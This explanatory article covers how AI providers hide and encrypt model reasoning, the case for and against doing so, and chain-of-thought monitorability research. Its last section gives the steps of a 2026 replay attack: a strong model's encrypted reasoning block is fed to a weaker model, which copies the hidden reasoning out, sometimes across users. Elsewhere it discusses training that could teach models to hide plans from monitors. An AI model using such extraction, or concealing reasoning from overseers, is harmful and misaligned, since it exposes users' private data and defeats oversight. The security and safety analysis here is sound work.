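# How frontier AI providers protect hidden model reasoning and backend data from exposure to users

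## Model outputs that users do not see

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer a hard question. The companies that run them usually hide this reasoning from users. These companies also hold the models themselves, the instructions given to them, past conversations and usage records. Some of this material is commercially valuable because competitors could learn from it, and some is private because it concerns users.

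Four parties have a stake in who sees what. The *provider* runs the model, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. An *application developer* builds a product that uses the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The *end user* types the question. An *outsider* has no part in the exchange, and may be a rival company, an attacker or a stranger who finds a log file online. The *client* is the program outside the provider that sends the requests and receives the replies. The roles can overlap. A programmer who calls the API for her own purposes is both developer and end user, and she sees more than a visitor to a chat website does.

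### One request from question to answer

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* uses a question about the weather in Paris as its worked example. Suppose a user asks this question in a travel app that is an *agent*, a system in which the model can call outside tools as well as write text.

The client first assembles a request, placing a *system prompt* before the user's words. These standing instructions tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. The travel app's developer writes this one. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own for the ChatGPT and Claude apps, but apparently not for the API. For Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green tried to extract a provider's prompt through the API. He concluded that neither the GPT-5 models nor Claude have one in API mode, although both will produce a plausible fake when pressed. End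 users do not normally see system prompts, but providers can choose to disclose them. Anthropic publishes the default prompts for its web and mobile apps in its *Release Notes*.

Next the client has to add the conversation so far, because these APIs are often *stateless*, meaning the provider doesn't keep the conversation between requests. If the user follows up with "What about tomorrow?", the model can understand the question only if the client resends the earlier exchange. Providers also offer to store the conversation themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since November 2, 2026 developers have been able to use "message threads", in which Anthropic's server stores the conversation and deletes it within an hour after its last use.

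The app may also add *memory*, meaning notes from earlier conversations. Since July 10, 2026, memory in the Claude app has consisted of separate, categorized entries that the model reads and updates during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A five-word question can therefore reach the model with a good deal of personal context that the user did not type.

The model receives all this as *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of one, and it writes its output one token at a time. At each step $t$, it computes a probability $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for every token in its vocabulary, given all the previous tokens, and the provider's software picks one. Nearly all of these *token probabilities* stay on the provider's machines, though some APIs return a few. The sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has a field for them, `logprobs`, but it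 is empty.

The probabilities depend on the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider and read everything it writes, so the provider must keep the weights secret to keep anything else about the model secret.

To answer the Paris question, the model first writes *raw reasoning*, the full text of its working, also called its chain of thought. It then writes a *tool call*, a short structured request to run a function, here `get_weather`. The client runs the function and gets back "20°C, sunny". The developer can read both the call and the result because the developer's software handles them. The end user sees whatever the app displays, which might be a status line or nothing.

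With the tool call, the developer receives an *encrypted reasoning block*, which contains the raw reasoning in a form the developer cannot read, and sometimes a *reasoning summary*. The client must return the block complete and unmodified when it sends the weather result to Anthropic. Anthropic's server decrypts the block and gives the reasoning back to the model, which continues from where it stopped and writes the answer. OpenAI provides encrypted blocks for the same purpose to developers who use its API without server-side storage.

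Developers are told how many reasoning tokens a model used because they pay for them. OpenAI's sample bill lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024, or about 86%, were reasoning that the developer cannot read. Anthropic reports its reasoning token count in a usage field, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* recommends for tracking costs.

The provider may keep logs of requests and responses for a time after the answer arrives. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 models. Customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores nothing after returning the response, cannot use the 5.2 models without Anthropic's express permission. Developers also keep their own records, and since October 2026 Anthropic has let them export traces of their requests to monitoring tools.

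For a closed commercial model, access normally looks like this:

| Material | Provider | Application developer | End user | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes, for its own app | Usually not | No, unless published |
| Raw reasoning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasoning summary | Yes | On request, where the provider offers one | If the app shows it | No |
| Encrypted reasoning block | Can decrypt it | Holds it but cannot read it | Holds it only when running the client | Only if someone shares it |
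| Tool calls and results | Yes | Yes | What the app displays | No |
| Memory | Yes, when it enters a request | Yes, for its own app | Depends on the app | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Only those the API returns | No | No |
| Count of reasoning tokens | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Logs | Yes, while it retains them | Its own records | Often the chat history | No |
| Model weights | Yes | No | No | No |

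The encrypted block is the only thing the provider hides from developers that leaves the provider's servers. It sits on a machine that the provider does not control.

### Reading and altering

A secret held by someone else needs protection for both its *confidentiality* (who can read it) and its *integrity* (who can alter or replace it). Either can fail without the other. A user who gets an app to print its system prompt has broken confidentiality, but the prompt is unchanged. An attacker can also tamper with what a model reads without learning any secret, for example by planting a false sentence in a weather report, knowing that an agent will fetch it.

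Stateless APIs make the integrity of a model's reasoning a practical concern. The client holds the transcript as plain text, so it can change earlier questions and even the model's earlier answers before sending the conversation back. If the client could also write the reasoning, it could give the model false reasoning to continue from.

Authenticated encryption addresses both concerns at once. It takes four inputs. The *key* $K$ is a secret number that the provider keeps. The *nonce* $N$ is a number that the provider uses only once with that key, so that the same text encrypted twice looks different each time. The *plaintext* $P$ is the raw reasoning. The *associated data* $A$ is information that stays readable but that the provider wants to check along with the rest, for instance which model wrote the reasoning. Encryption turns these into an unreadable *ciphertext* $C$ and a short *authentication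 tag* $T$:

$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(N, A, P)$$

When the client returns the block, the provider uses the key $K$ to check the tag against $N$, $A$ and $C$. If even one bit has changed, the check fails and the provider rejects the block. Otherwise, the provider recovers $P$. A client without $K$ cannot read the reasoning or forge a block that passes the check.

Outsiders have had to infer from the blocks' behavior that the providers use this scheme. No provider had published a detailed description of its mechanism by July 2026, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). Green reported on Cryptography Engineering that the blocks grow and shrink with the amount of reasoning and that tampering with the encrypted parts produces an error. Panfilov and colleagues report that a block also has a header, which can give the model's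 name, block type, version and key identity.

A valid tag proves that someone with the key made this exact block, but not that the block belongs to the conversation where it appears. To prove that too, the provider would have to bind the block to its conversation, for example by including the conversation's identifier in the associated data. The flaw that researchers disclosed in August 2026 arose because unaltered blocks still worked when moved elsewhere.

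### From o1 to 2026

Providers have not always hidden reasoning, and they have changed their minds about it within months. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company announced that it would not show users the raw chains of thought, after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model. It showed them a model-written summary instead. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reports that developers at first paid for every reasoning token but did not receive even the summary. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called the invisible tokens "a frustrating detail".

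The Chinese company DeepSeek instead let users see its R1 model's reasoning when it released the model on January 20, 2025. In its announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek told API users that they could access the chain of thought. Asimov's Addendum describes the display of reasoning as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western companies. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone with the hardware could run R1 and read its reasoning, regardless of what DeepSeek displayed on its own site.

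DeepSeek (2025) expressly allowed *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, and released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. A provider that sells access to a closed model has an interest in preventing distillation, because rivals could train their models on any reasoning that users can see.

Anthropic at first let users see its model's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, 2025, five weeks after R1, showed its thought process "in raw form" (*Claude's extended thinking*, 2025). But Anthropic would encrypt any part that touched on potentially harmful matters, such as cyber attacks or dangerous weapons, and show a notice in its place. The company called the visible thought process a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models.

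It did so in under three months. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for May 22, 2025 record that the new Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning by default, with the full reasoning encrypted in a field named `signature`. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reported the change the same day. Anthropic's *Claude 4* explains that a smaller model condensed only the long thought processes, about 5% of the total, and that most were short enough to display in full. Developers who needed the raw text could ask the sales department for it.

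The standard API no longer includes that allowance. Anthropic now states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, and most of its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI also does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and its API responses include summaries only if the developer opts in. Panfilov and colleagues list Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers that have stopped returning reasoning as plain text. By mid-2026, then, all three companies withheld the readable reasoning and gave the client an encrypted copy to keep.

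### Protecting secrets and granting access

This raises two security questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how a provider should protect the hidden material: which parts to encrypt, how to ensure an encrypted block is used only where it belongs, what to log and how long to keep it, and what a reply's length or timing may reveal. The second is how secure a provider and its systems must be before anyone trusts them with sensitive data, working tools or a private network.

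Keeping a model's hidden text secret does not prevent an agent from doing harm. If a developer connects an AI travel agent to a user's mailbox so that it can find flight bookings, a malicious email could induce the agent to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger, even if the provider securely encrypts all of the agent's reasoning. Conversely, an agent that reveals its system prompt to anyone who asks may do little damage if the prompt contains no secrets and the agent can only look up the weather.

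## What users are shown instead of raw reasoning, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning, DeepSeek does not, and xAI's practice has varied by model. The obvious reasons for hiding it are competition and harmful content. OpenAI also says it can monitor a model better if nobody has trained the model's reasoning to look presentable.

### Current practice at five providers

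A developer who asks OpenAI for a reasoning summary gets a few sentences written as if the model were thinking aloud. In the company's sample, which asks for the capital of France, the summary describes the model considering a mention of the city's history, art and culture before settling on a direct, six-word answer. OpenAI may require developers to verify their organization before they can get summaries from its latest models. Even then, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the o3 and o3-pro models sometimes leave the summary out, particularly when the request includes tools. This omission is awkward because a developer whose model can act through tools has more reason than most to want to know why it acted.

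ChatGPT users don't have to request details of the model's reasoning. Willison noted at o1's launch that the app displayed them, though not the raw tokens. The provider decides whether to show these details in its own app, while developers decide for applications that use the API.

Anthropic lets API developers choose how to display a model's reasoning. Its newer models omit the reasoning summary by default, which makes the answer start arriving sooner but does not lower the price. If the developer asks for a summary, a separate model writes it. A beta setting for agents withholds the reasoning but returns short progress notes for the person watching. In Anthropic's example, the note gives the cause of a failing login test and the name of the file the model is about to edit.

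Google's API also returns summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes them as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts". Google warns that a requested summary may still be empty, for instance when the model did little reasoning.

How much reasoning developers can see from xAI's Grok models has depended on the model and its host. Grok 3 Mini, released in April 2025, makes its raw traces accessible, according to Box's model card. Grok Code Fast 1, released that August, returns summarized traces on Oracle's cloud, according to Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1*. On Google's cloud, developers using Grok get a count of reasoning tokens but no reasoning text (Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*). xAI's *Model Capabilities* also describes encrypted reasoning blocks, which grok-4.7 includes in every reply from xAI's Responses API,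 whether or not the developer requests them.

DeepSeek still returns the reasoning as readable text, in a field beside the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains.

| Provider | Readable reasoning through the API | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary on request | Only from its open-weight gpt-oss models |
| Anthropic | Summary, on request for newer models | No |
| Google | Summary on request, sometimes empty | No |
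| xAI | Depends on the model and host | Yes for Grok 3 Mini in 2025; encrypted for grok-4.7 |
| DeepSeek | Full text | Yes |

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception to its policy of hiding raw reasoning. OpenAI published their weights, so anyone who hosts the models can read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells hosts that the raw text is there for analysis and safety research, and that they should not show it to end users because it might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, and says its own products use a summarizer model that also blocks harmful content.

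OpenAI has been stricter with its closed models. Soon after o1's release in September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed some users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning, warning them that they could lose access. On several recent Anthropic models, the API may automatically refuse a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

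### Reasons for hiding it

OpenAI's o1 announcement listed competitive advantage among its reasons without elaborating. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies training models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* is more explicit, stating that the company encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation. It adds a safety argument that a copied model can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic built around the original. The commercial motive is easy to believe, since a copier can learn more from reasoning than from answers. But secrecy for that reason serves the provider, and users who gain nothing from it may fairly ask for something in return.

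At least one demonstration supports the worry about harmful content. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think in depth about why certain cars are easy to steal, and then to write only advice for car makers. The visible answer was harmless, but the reasoning, which they decoded by having a weaker Claude model transcribe it, described how thieves exploit the weaknesses. Providers train models to keep harmful material out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning, so a user who can read the reasoning may find harmful material that isn't in the answer.

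This is a good argument for filtering but a weaker one for hiding everything, because a provider can remove the dangerous passages and display the rest, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Any filter will miss some of these passages, but a summarizer can miss them too. OpenAI's system card for o1 reported inappropriate content in 0.06% of summaries.

OpenAI's monitoring argument appears in the o1 announcement, where the company wrote that it might one day want to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies or please users. OpenAI hid the reasoning because it did not want users to see it without that training.

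OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But if training penalizes a model whenever it writes down a plan to cheat on a test, the model might learn either not to cheat or to cheat without writing down the plan. In the second case, the monitor would have nothing to find.

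However, this is an argument against *training* on reasoning. It supports hiding the reasoning only if showing it would lead the provider to train on it. That could happen because a company will want to stop its model from producing offensive reasoning that millions of people can see. Also, if users rate whole responses, their ratings may reflect the reasoning as well as the answer. But the company can also filter what it displays and feed nothing back into training. OpenAI's advice to gpt-oss hosts describes this arrangement, in which a second model filters the reasoning before users see it.

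The nearest evidence suggests that, for now, models don't write their reasoning very differently just because they know people will read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concedes that these instructions are stand-ins for deliberate concealment, and it does not yet know why the scores are so low or whether they will stay that way.

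### When graders saw the reasoning

Hiding reasoning from users does not by itself keep it out of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, published in May 2026 by Micah Carroll and four colleagues at OpenAI, reports that some graders could see the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of the model in training. The graders were language models, and OpenAI found the problem by running a system it had built to detect such access over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

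These details come from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety organization, commented on a draft, and OpenAI revised it in response. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, affecting 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to the review.

Carroll and colleagues looked for damage in several ways. They compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. A score for how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. They repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which again left this score unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also described experiments in which various amounts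 of training on reasoning did not change various properties of it. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the training of any of the released models did.

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly accepted the conclusion that the damage was probably small. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining worry is about rare but important statements. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, that would be 15 in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). An average over graders would not reveal such a small effect, and the monitoring score might not change either. But there was so much training that the model could still learn to leave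 such statements out. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed signs of this sort at perhaps 3%. OpenAI could narrow the estimate by disclosing how much reinforcement learning it does, but it treats that number as commercially sensitive.

Reasoning can become hard to read for other reasons, even if no user ever sees it. Training on answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. A new model trained on an older one's outputs may inherit its habits. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted as another cause. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that reasoning can become obscure even without training pressure on it. They also proposed training objectives that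 make reasoning easier to monitor, so a blanket rule against training on it may be too simple.

The monitoring argument is therefore only a modest reason to hide reasoning. Hiding removes one temptation to train on the reasoning, but a provider that wants credit for not training on it would do better to show how it checks its training runs, as OpenAI partly did here.

### The case for showing it

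Users have an interest in the reasoning because a model may copy their personal details or passwords into it. A user who can't read the text can't tell what it contains or delete the sensitive parts before sharing a transcript. Panfilov and colleagues think providers should at least disclose when personal information enters hidden reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the encrypted reasoning blocks can hold private information that nobody would notice by inspecting a transcript. On four recent models, it responds by making a block usable only by the account that created it or a linked one, which helps keep strangers out but doesn't show the user what the block contains.

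Developers also want raw reasoning for debugging. If a model answers a long prompt incorrectly, its reasoning may show whether it misread the question, relied on a bad document or made an arithmetic mistake. Willison called the loss of these details "a big step backwards". A summary might reveal a misread question, but it is less likely to include the line where the arithmetic went wrong.

Hiding raw reasoning also limits oversight by people outside the companies, because researchers who study closed models usually have only answers and summaries to work from. When the 2026 flaw briefly made raw reasoning readable, Panfilov and colleagues found models reasoning about their own alignment and about the grader scoring them. Others could check long-standing guesses about hidden reasoning against real examples. The researchers argue that many users reading unedited reasoning would catch things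 that a small safety staff misses. This seems right for problems strange enough for an ordinary reader to notice, but a subtle deception might take a specialist to detect, and millions of readers without access to the training data could raise many false alarms.

Providers mostly reply that users still get the useful part of the reasoning. OpenAI admitted in the o1 announcement that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it would try to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas and give users the full benefit of the model's thinking while preventing misuse. That may well be true for users who only want a good answer, but summaries are less useful to those who want to check the model, because the provider chooses the second model that picks out the key ideas.

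As a compromise, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of models that are no longer at the frontier. Rivals would gain less from copying an outdated model, and outside researchers would get real reasoning to study. Choosing the date would be difficult. At the pace of 2026, a model that its maker considers old may still be better than what a smaller rival can build, and by the time nobody wants to copy it, few people may still use it. Providers would also need to keep filtering the reasoning, because dangerous information can remain dangerous after a model is outdated. Still, the proposal addresses the commercial objection better than immediate disclosure would, and a provider could try it on one retired model.

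Panfilov and colleagues also mention the option of deleting the reasoning after each turn. Some providers support this, and recent Qwen models from Alibaba have a setting for it. Deletion would limit what a shared transcript can leak, but it would not help outside oversight, and a model in the middle of a long task would lose its earlier reasoning.

### How accurate the summaries are

Much of the case for hiding reasoning therefore depends on the summaries. Outsiders normally can't check a summary because the reasoning it summarizes is hidden. However, Panfilov and colleagues report that decoding Claude's blocks gave them roughly five times as much reasoning as the summary did. They could not compare the decoded text with the original, but its length usually matched the number of reasoning tokens billed.

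A summary is supposed to be shorter, so the ratio alone isn't a problem. From it, a developer can tell that about four-fifths of the text is missing, but not which parts. It matters more whether the remaining fifth fairly describes what the model did.

In one case, the summary differed from the decoded reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which asks for the least total distance from a point to the corners of a pentagon. The summary describes an orderly attempt in which the model applies the law of cosines, identifies two right-angled triangles and sets up coordinates. In the decoded reasoning, the model first identifies the problem as a known one and states the correct answer, 60. It then starts on the geometry but soon breaks off to try to recall the answer again, attributes the problem to the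 2019 competition and considers 387 as a possible answer.

Someone reading the summary would think the model had worked out the solution, when it may have largely recalled it. This hardly matters to a student doing homework, but it matters a good deal to a researcher using the problem to measure mathematical ability, or to anyone who treats the described method as evidence that the answer is right.

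A summary can also make reasoning look more readable than it is. The same researchers decoded GPT-5 reasoning written in clipped fragments with words missing, and such text appeared to be more common in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. If a summarizer turns such fragments into smooth sentences, the user can follow them more easily but loses a warning sign that the original reasoning is hard to read and therefore harder to monitor.

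Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries, but they found them while studying something else and did not check a random sample, so their examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. A provider could easily measure the rate because it has both the raw reasoning and the summaries. Independent reviewers could compare a few thousand pairs for it without any of them being published.

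### Reasoning that never becomes text

The argument so far assumes that a model's reasoning exists as text that someone could show. Reports in September 2026 cast some doubt on this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, The Information reported on September 1 that Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth" or "opaque recurrence".

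An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed stack of processing layers each time it writes a token. It has to write out a long chain of thought as text because it needs the earlier tokens to continue from. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, which no one can read as sentences.

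Astra reportedly makes limited use of the technique, but the reports do not establish how much of its reasoning takes this form. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was "extremely concerned" but did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt worry mainly that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence until little or none of the reasoning appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had worked to preserve and use chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, and that this remained a core goal. In the quoted reply, he did not dispute the technique or give a figure for its use.

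If the reports are right, Astra still writes reasoning that OpenAI could show, summarize or encrypt. But even the complete text would omit some of the model's reasoning, and neither readers nor OpenAI's own monitors could determine how much. If future models used more recurrence, a promise to publish their reasoning would cover less of it. The older models that Panfilov and colleagues want opened would still have most of their reasoning in words.

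## Encrypted reasoning blocks and the 2026 replay flaw

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give the client an encrypted copy of a model's hidden reasoning instead of keeping it on their own servers. The client sends this copy back with later requests. In 2026, researchers found that, without breaking the encryption, they could induce the providers' own models to write out what the copies contained.

### Why the reasoning leaves the server

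When a model calls a tool, it stops and waits for the result. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted block to a "save state" for this pause. Without the block, the model would receive the result but not the reasoning that led to the call, and would have to work out again what to do next.

Storing the reasoning until the result arrives would cost the provider money, and some customers don't want the provider to keep anything. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, encrypted reasoning is for developers who have switched storage off and for organizations with zero data retention. OpenAI treats storage as off for zero-retention organizations even if a request enables it. With storage off, only the customer has the conversation between requests, so the customer has to hold the reasoning too. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025, when its developer guide linked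 the signature on each block to "our stateless APIs".

A provider could also discard the reasoning after each answer. Older Claude models come close to this, since they keep the reasoning only until they finish the current reply. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving a model its earlier reasoning because this makes it more capable and cheaper to run.

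Developers may also want to change models mid-conversation, for example to finish an easy task on a cheaper one. If every model in a family can read the same blocks, the new model can continue from the old one's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues, whose attack depended on the blocks being so portable, think this convenience helps explain why providers made them that way.

### A block's path through two turns

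Google's *Thought signatures* works through an example in which a user asks an assistant to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure.

1. The model reasons about the request and decides to look up the flight. Google encrypts this reasoning and attaches it to the model's call to `check_flight`.
2. The client looks up the flight and learns that it will leave late, at noon. It resends the conversation so far, with the encrypted block in the same place, and adds the result.
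3. The server checks the block, decrypts it and gives the reasoning back to the model. The model continues from there and calls `book_taxi` for 10 a.m., and this call comes with a second block.
4. The client books the taxi and resends everything, including both blocks. The model tells the user what it has done, and the first turn ends.

Suppose the user now asks for the taxi to come half an hour earlier. To start this second turn, the client sends the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. At this point, Google no longer rejects the request if the blocks from the first turn are missing, although it advises developers to return them. Anthropic also lets developers leave out reasoning from earlier turns, but they can't remove a block from between two that they keep. On Claude models that retain earlier reasoning, the client sends the first turn's blocks back with every new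 message, and the customer pays for that reasoning again as input.

Google checks the authentication tag. It also returns an error if a block that Gemini 3 needs is missing, mainly because the model performs better with it. A genuine block from a different conversation could pass both checks.

### What providers document and what outsiders infer

The three companies package the blocks differently.

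| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | `encrypted_content` | `signature` | `thoughtSignature` |
| Position in the reply | In a separate reasoning item | In a separate thinking block | On a tool call or the last part of the reply |
| When the client receives it | When the developer requests it | With every thinking block | With Gemini 3 tool calls, and often with other replies |
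| When the client should return it | On later turns, if the developer manages the conversation | Always while a tool call is in progress; preferably on later turns | Always for Gemini 3 tool calls in the current turn; preferably on later turns |
| Encryption (outsiders' inference) | Probably Fernet | Probably GCM or ChaCha | Some form of authenticated encryption |

OpenAI's reasoning item also has an identifier and a `content` field, according to a schema in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. The field holds readable reasoning for the gpt-oss models, but it is empty in a GPT-5.6 Luna reply that Willison posted in August 2026, where a long encrypted string follows it.

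If the readable field beside Anthropic's `signature` arrives empty, the server ignores any text the client adds to it, so a user can't feed Claude false reasoning that way. When Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning, the API may return that part in a `redacted_thinking` block, which has no readable field.

Google's blocks never expire, according to Google Cloud, so a developer can store a conversation and resume it months later. Anyone else who obtains the stored conversation could also resume it unless Google checks who is sending the request.

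The last row of the table is based mostly on Green's work for Cryptography Engineering. He guessed that OpenAI's blocks follow Fernet, a public standard for encrypted tokens. Willison's sample is consistent with that guess. A Fernet token begins with a version number and its creation time, and the first characters of Willison's block decode to August 11, 2026, the date of his post.

Green found Anthropic's format much more complicated, with several opaque fields, including one of 64 bytes. His tests found no digital signature, despite the name `signature`. The length of the nonces suggested GCM or ChaCha, two common ways of encrypting and authenticating data. He did not analyze Google's format, and Panfilov and colleagues describe it only as the same general kind of authenticated encryption.

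### Green's replay tests

Green came across the blocks while setting up an AI agent to use Claude. The API returned an error about a signature in a thinking block, and he wondered why anyone would sign a model's thoughts. He spent the weekend testing what he could do with the blocks.

Altered blocks caused errors, even when he only swapped one of Anthropic's opaque fields for the same field from another block. He found no way to read the contents or change them undetected.

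OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old, unaltered blocks out of order in the same session, in different sessions, and even under different accounts. OpenAI also accepted one model's blocks in requests to another, but the Claude models were "fussy" about this.

To test whether a server that accepts a replayed block also uses its contents, Green had one session reason about a social security number, then replayed the encrypted block in a new session on another account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number there without any prompting. The number could only have come from the block, so the model must have read the decrypted reasoning.

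But most replays had no such visible effect, and Green couldn't extract hidden text at will. When he asked a model to think about a secret without revealing it, the model mostly complied, even after he replayed the block in a new session. He suspected that some wording would get around this, and published partly so that someone else could look for it.

Green inferred from the successful replays that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers' reasoning. This is the simplest explanation, but the tests don't quite prove it. The replays would also have worked if a provider had a separate key for each account, marked each block to show which key it needed, and decrypted the block without checking who sent it. The tests do show that neither company rejected a block because it came from another account.

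If the provider uses only one key, that matters most to customers with zero data retention. The provider keeps no copy of their conversations, but someone who stole the key could read the reasoning in any transcript they had saved, if the thief could also obtain the transcript. With separate keys, a thief would need to steal many more keys to read the same transcripts.

A shared key also puts more strain on the nonces, because a repeat under the same key can reveal information about both texts and, with GCM or ChaCha, help an attacker forge blocks. Green thought that Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were "probably a bit too short". If a provider chooses 12-byte (96-bit) nonces at random, the chance that at least two of $n$ blocks share one is roughly

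$$\frac{n^2}{2^{97}}$$

For a trillion blocks, the probability of an accidental repeat is about 6 in a million. With one global key, however, $n$ includes every block the provider has issued under that key.

Green reported his results to both companies through their bug bounty programs. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and Green sent his scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in the replays or in the length and timing leaks he had also reported, but that it might warn developers in its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Anthropic's response to the providers generally, although Green attributes it only to Anthropic.

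Anthropic's position was defensible at the time, and Green called it "a fine decision", apart from the trust it placed in application developers. He had mostly recovered things he had put into the reasoning himself. He still urged both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before someone found a harmful use for them, and by early July Panfilov and colleagues had found several.

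### Reading one model's reasoning through another

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish replays by where the block comes from:

- **Across sessions:** a user sends a block from one of her conversations in another, or out of order in the same one. This lets her give the model a history that never happened.
- **Across users:** someone sends a block from another person's conversation. If he can also get a model to reveal the contents, he can read reasoning about that person's data.
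- **Across models:** a user sends one model's block to a different model from the same provider.

The researchers' main attack combined replay across sessions with replay across models. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, and they also filter requests and answers, but their cheaper models often have weaker defenses. With only ordinary API access, the researchers took a block from a strong model, attached it to a request to a weaker one and got the weaker model to copy out the reasoning as its answer.

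Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the attack with a small arithmetic problem. In the first session, Claude Opus 4.8 finds the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. The client receives the answer, 5,003, and an encrypted reasoning block. In the second session, the client sends the same block to Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku writes out how Opus tried several small primes before finding that 8,139,881 = 1,627 × 5,003.

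The attacker doesn't need the key, because the provider's server decrypts the block, as it would in any continuing conversation, and passes the text to a model that the attacker can persuade to repeat it. Cryptographers call such a system a *decryption oracle* because it decrypts what people send it without giving them the key. Monitoring Opus for attempts to extract its reasoning wouldn't help, since Opus receives only a question about prime factors.

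Green had tried something similar without much success. Panfilov and colleagues succeeded by looking for the most compliant model that could read each block. Their July tests covered six models from each company:

| Family | Which blocks the models could use | Model that did the decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Any tested model's, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's | Haiku 4.5 |
| GPT | The GPT-5.6 models could use one another's and those of older models; older models could use only their own | GPT-5.6 Luna |
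| Gemini | Any tested model's | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

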